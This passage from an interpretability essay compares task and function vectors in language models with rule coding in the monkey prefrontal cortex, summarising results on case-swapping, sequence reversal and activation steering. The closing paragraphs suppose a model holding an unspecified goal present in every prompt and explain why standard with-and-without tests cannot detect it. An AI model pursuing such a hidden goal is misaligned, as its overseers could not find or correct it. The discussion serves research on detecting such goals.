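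Antonyms also show that the vector does more than shift one word's representation to another's. If a fixed shift v turned "hot" into "cold" and also turned "cold" into "hot", applying it twice would return to the start, so 2v would be zero and v would do nothing. The vector must instead change how later layers treat the word, and those layers must respond nonlinearly. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors lost most of their effect when inserted in late layers, which fits this explanation. In the simple example of a rule and a picture, a nonlinear step also had to follow the point where the rule was changed.

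### Where a single vector fails

The rule and the input are less separate in these models than the success rates suggest. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors formed without special training are "often weak and entangled with information from input queries". That is presumably why Hendel and colleagues needed a substitute query. The 2025 paper also proposes an extra training objective that makes a network form a task vector independent of the query. Its experiments used synthetic tasks, so they show that training can produce this separation, but not that large models already have it.

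Some rules don't fit into one vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts like one example blended from all the examples in the prompt. In the simplified models they analyse, a single example defines a rule W whose outputs all lie on one line. This limits tasks that run in both directions, such as swapping the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". If W turns x into y and y into x, then both are outputs and lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives x = cy, so c² = 1 and y is either x or −x. Such a rule can therefore only copy its input or reverse its sign.

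They tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt.

| Task | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with a task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Upper to lower case | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Swap the case | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Copy the letter | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Give the antonym | 0.83 | 0.73 |

With the vector for swapping case, the model usually found the right letter but guessed its case. Copying worked, and so did antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as the sign-reversing case. The results for translating in both directions are less clear-cut, because the model scored only 0.54 to 0.70 even with examples. With the vector, it scored 0.35 to 0.47.

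The pattern is good evidence for the conjecture, but the proof covers only transformers with a simplified form of attention, and other explanations for Llama's failure remain possible. Dong and colleagues also inserted a different vector at each arrow in a prompt that contained a few examples. On two-way tasks with two examples, this raised a larger Llama model's accuracy from 62.4% to 64.5%, a small improvement given that the standard deviation across trials was about 2 points.

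Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, found a similar limit in four newer models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. With task vectors, the models scored 87 to 95% on converting text to upper case but 1 to 9% on reversing a sequence. Given eight examples instead, they scored 22 to 67% on reversal. Function vectors did better on some of the hard tasks. On removing duplicates, the larger Qwen model scored 57% with function vectors and 77% with examples, but both Llama models scored only 2% with function vectors.

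Xiong and colleagues explain the failures by working out what the examples do to an attention head. A head's output is a weighted average over the tokens it attends to, with weights that add up to 1. When examples are present, some fraction w of the weight stays on the other tokens, and the rest goes to the examples and brings in a contribution b. If u′ is what the head would produce without the examples, its actual output is

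u = w u′ + b.

This holds exactly for any input. Suppose w is ½ and b is 3. A head that would have produced 2 then produces 4, and one that would have produced 6 still produces 6. Because the examples change the two outputs by different amounts, no fixed addition can reproduce their effect.

The researchers averaged w and b for every head over a set of queries and applied the averages to new queries without examples. Accuracy on reversing a sequence rose to between 31 and 60%, close to what the models achieved with examples and in two cases higher. Transferring the rule therefore required scaling signals as well as adding to them. Similarly, in some models of the prefrontal cortex, the current rule changes how strongly evidence counts.

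The rule for reversing a sequence is also spread across tokens. In the smaller Qwen model, the researchers could reproduce the upper-case task perfectly by changing only the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the arrow-like markers around the query. Doing the same for reversal gave 8% accuracy, which rose to 39% when they also changed the query tokens and the tokens the model was generating. A search confined to the last token, where the 2023 studies looked, would find the upper-case rule but miss most of the reversal rule.

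Refusing certain requests is closer to a lasting disposition than any of these tasks. Xiong and colleagues list refusal among the behaviours researchers have studied with activation steering, which edits a model's activations to change its behaviour. They cite a finding that a scaling plus a shift describes refusal better than a shift alone. This suggests that editing activations can change such a disposition, but that adding a single vector does so imperfectly.

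### What the parallel with the prefrontal cortex leaves out

In the monkey experiments, every task variable has a value on every trial, since there is always a rule in force and always a picture. Most features in a language model are absent from any given sentence, as most sentences don't mention a dog and aren't in French. The methods for separating these features rely on this sparseness. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each pattern of activity from a few directions out of a very large set. Applied to two or three variables that are always present, it would have nothing sparse to find. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis by Orhan and Ma of neural populations in which every variable always has a value. In Orhan and Ma's model, mixing two stimuli by averaging made each harder to recover, and did more damage than halving the strength of the neurons'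 responses. When features are sparse, a readout with a threshold can avoid much of this loss, so results about mixing in one setting need to be checked before they are applied to the other.

Researchers also have access to every activation in an open language model. Todd and colleagues could replace each of GPT-J's 448 heads in turn and run the same prompt again, while Rigotti and colleagues had to pool neurons from many sessions and could never repeat a trial exactly. Successful edits in a language model therefore show what is possible with complete access, but they are not evidence that a brain arranges its rules in the same way.

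Complete access to a network doesn't reveal what its features are, either. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well on several standard tests as fully trained ones. A good score can therefore be weak evidence that the method found the network's own features.

Comparing a brain's activity with a model's can't settle the matter either. Liu and colleagues show that if two systems each represent the same n features in m neurons, but arrange them randomly and independently, standard measures of similarity give roughly m/n. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, two such systems would score about 0.1. They could score lower than two systems that share only some of their features but compress them less.

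The monkeys learned their rules through weeks of reward for following them. A language model picks up the rule in a prompt within a single pass, without any change to its connections. Its training mainly rewarded predicting text, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A task vector is therefore more like the temporary setting a patient adopts after hearing the instructions than a disposition built in by training. Both groups tested their vectors by comparing the model's performance on a task with and without the vector. An aim the model has in every prompt would be present in both runs, so the comparison can't reveal it, just as a decoder can't detect a monkey's constant wish for liquid.

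Finally, the experimenters chose all of these rules and examples in advance, so they knew the right answers and could sort the prompts by task. The decoders in the monkey studies needed the same kind of labels. A developer worried about a goal that nobody specified has no labelled prompts. To make them, the developer would need situations in which the model pursues the goal and situations in which it doesn't, and choosing those requires a good guess about what the goal is.
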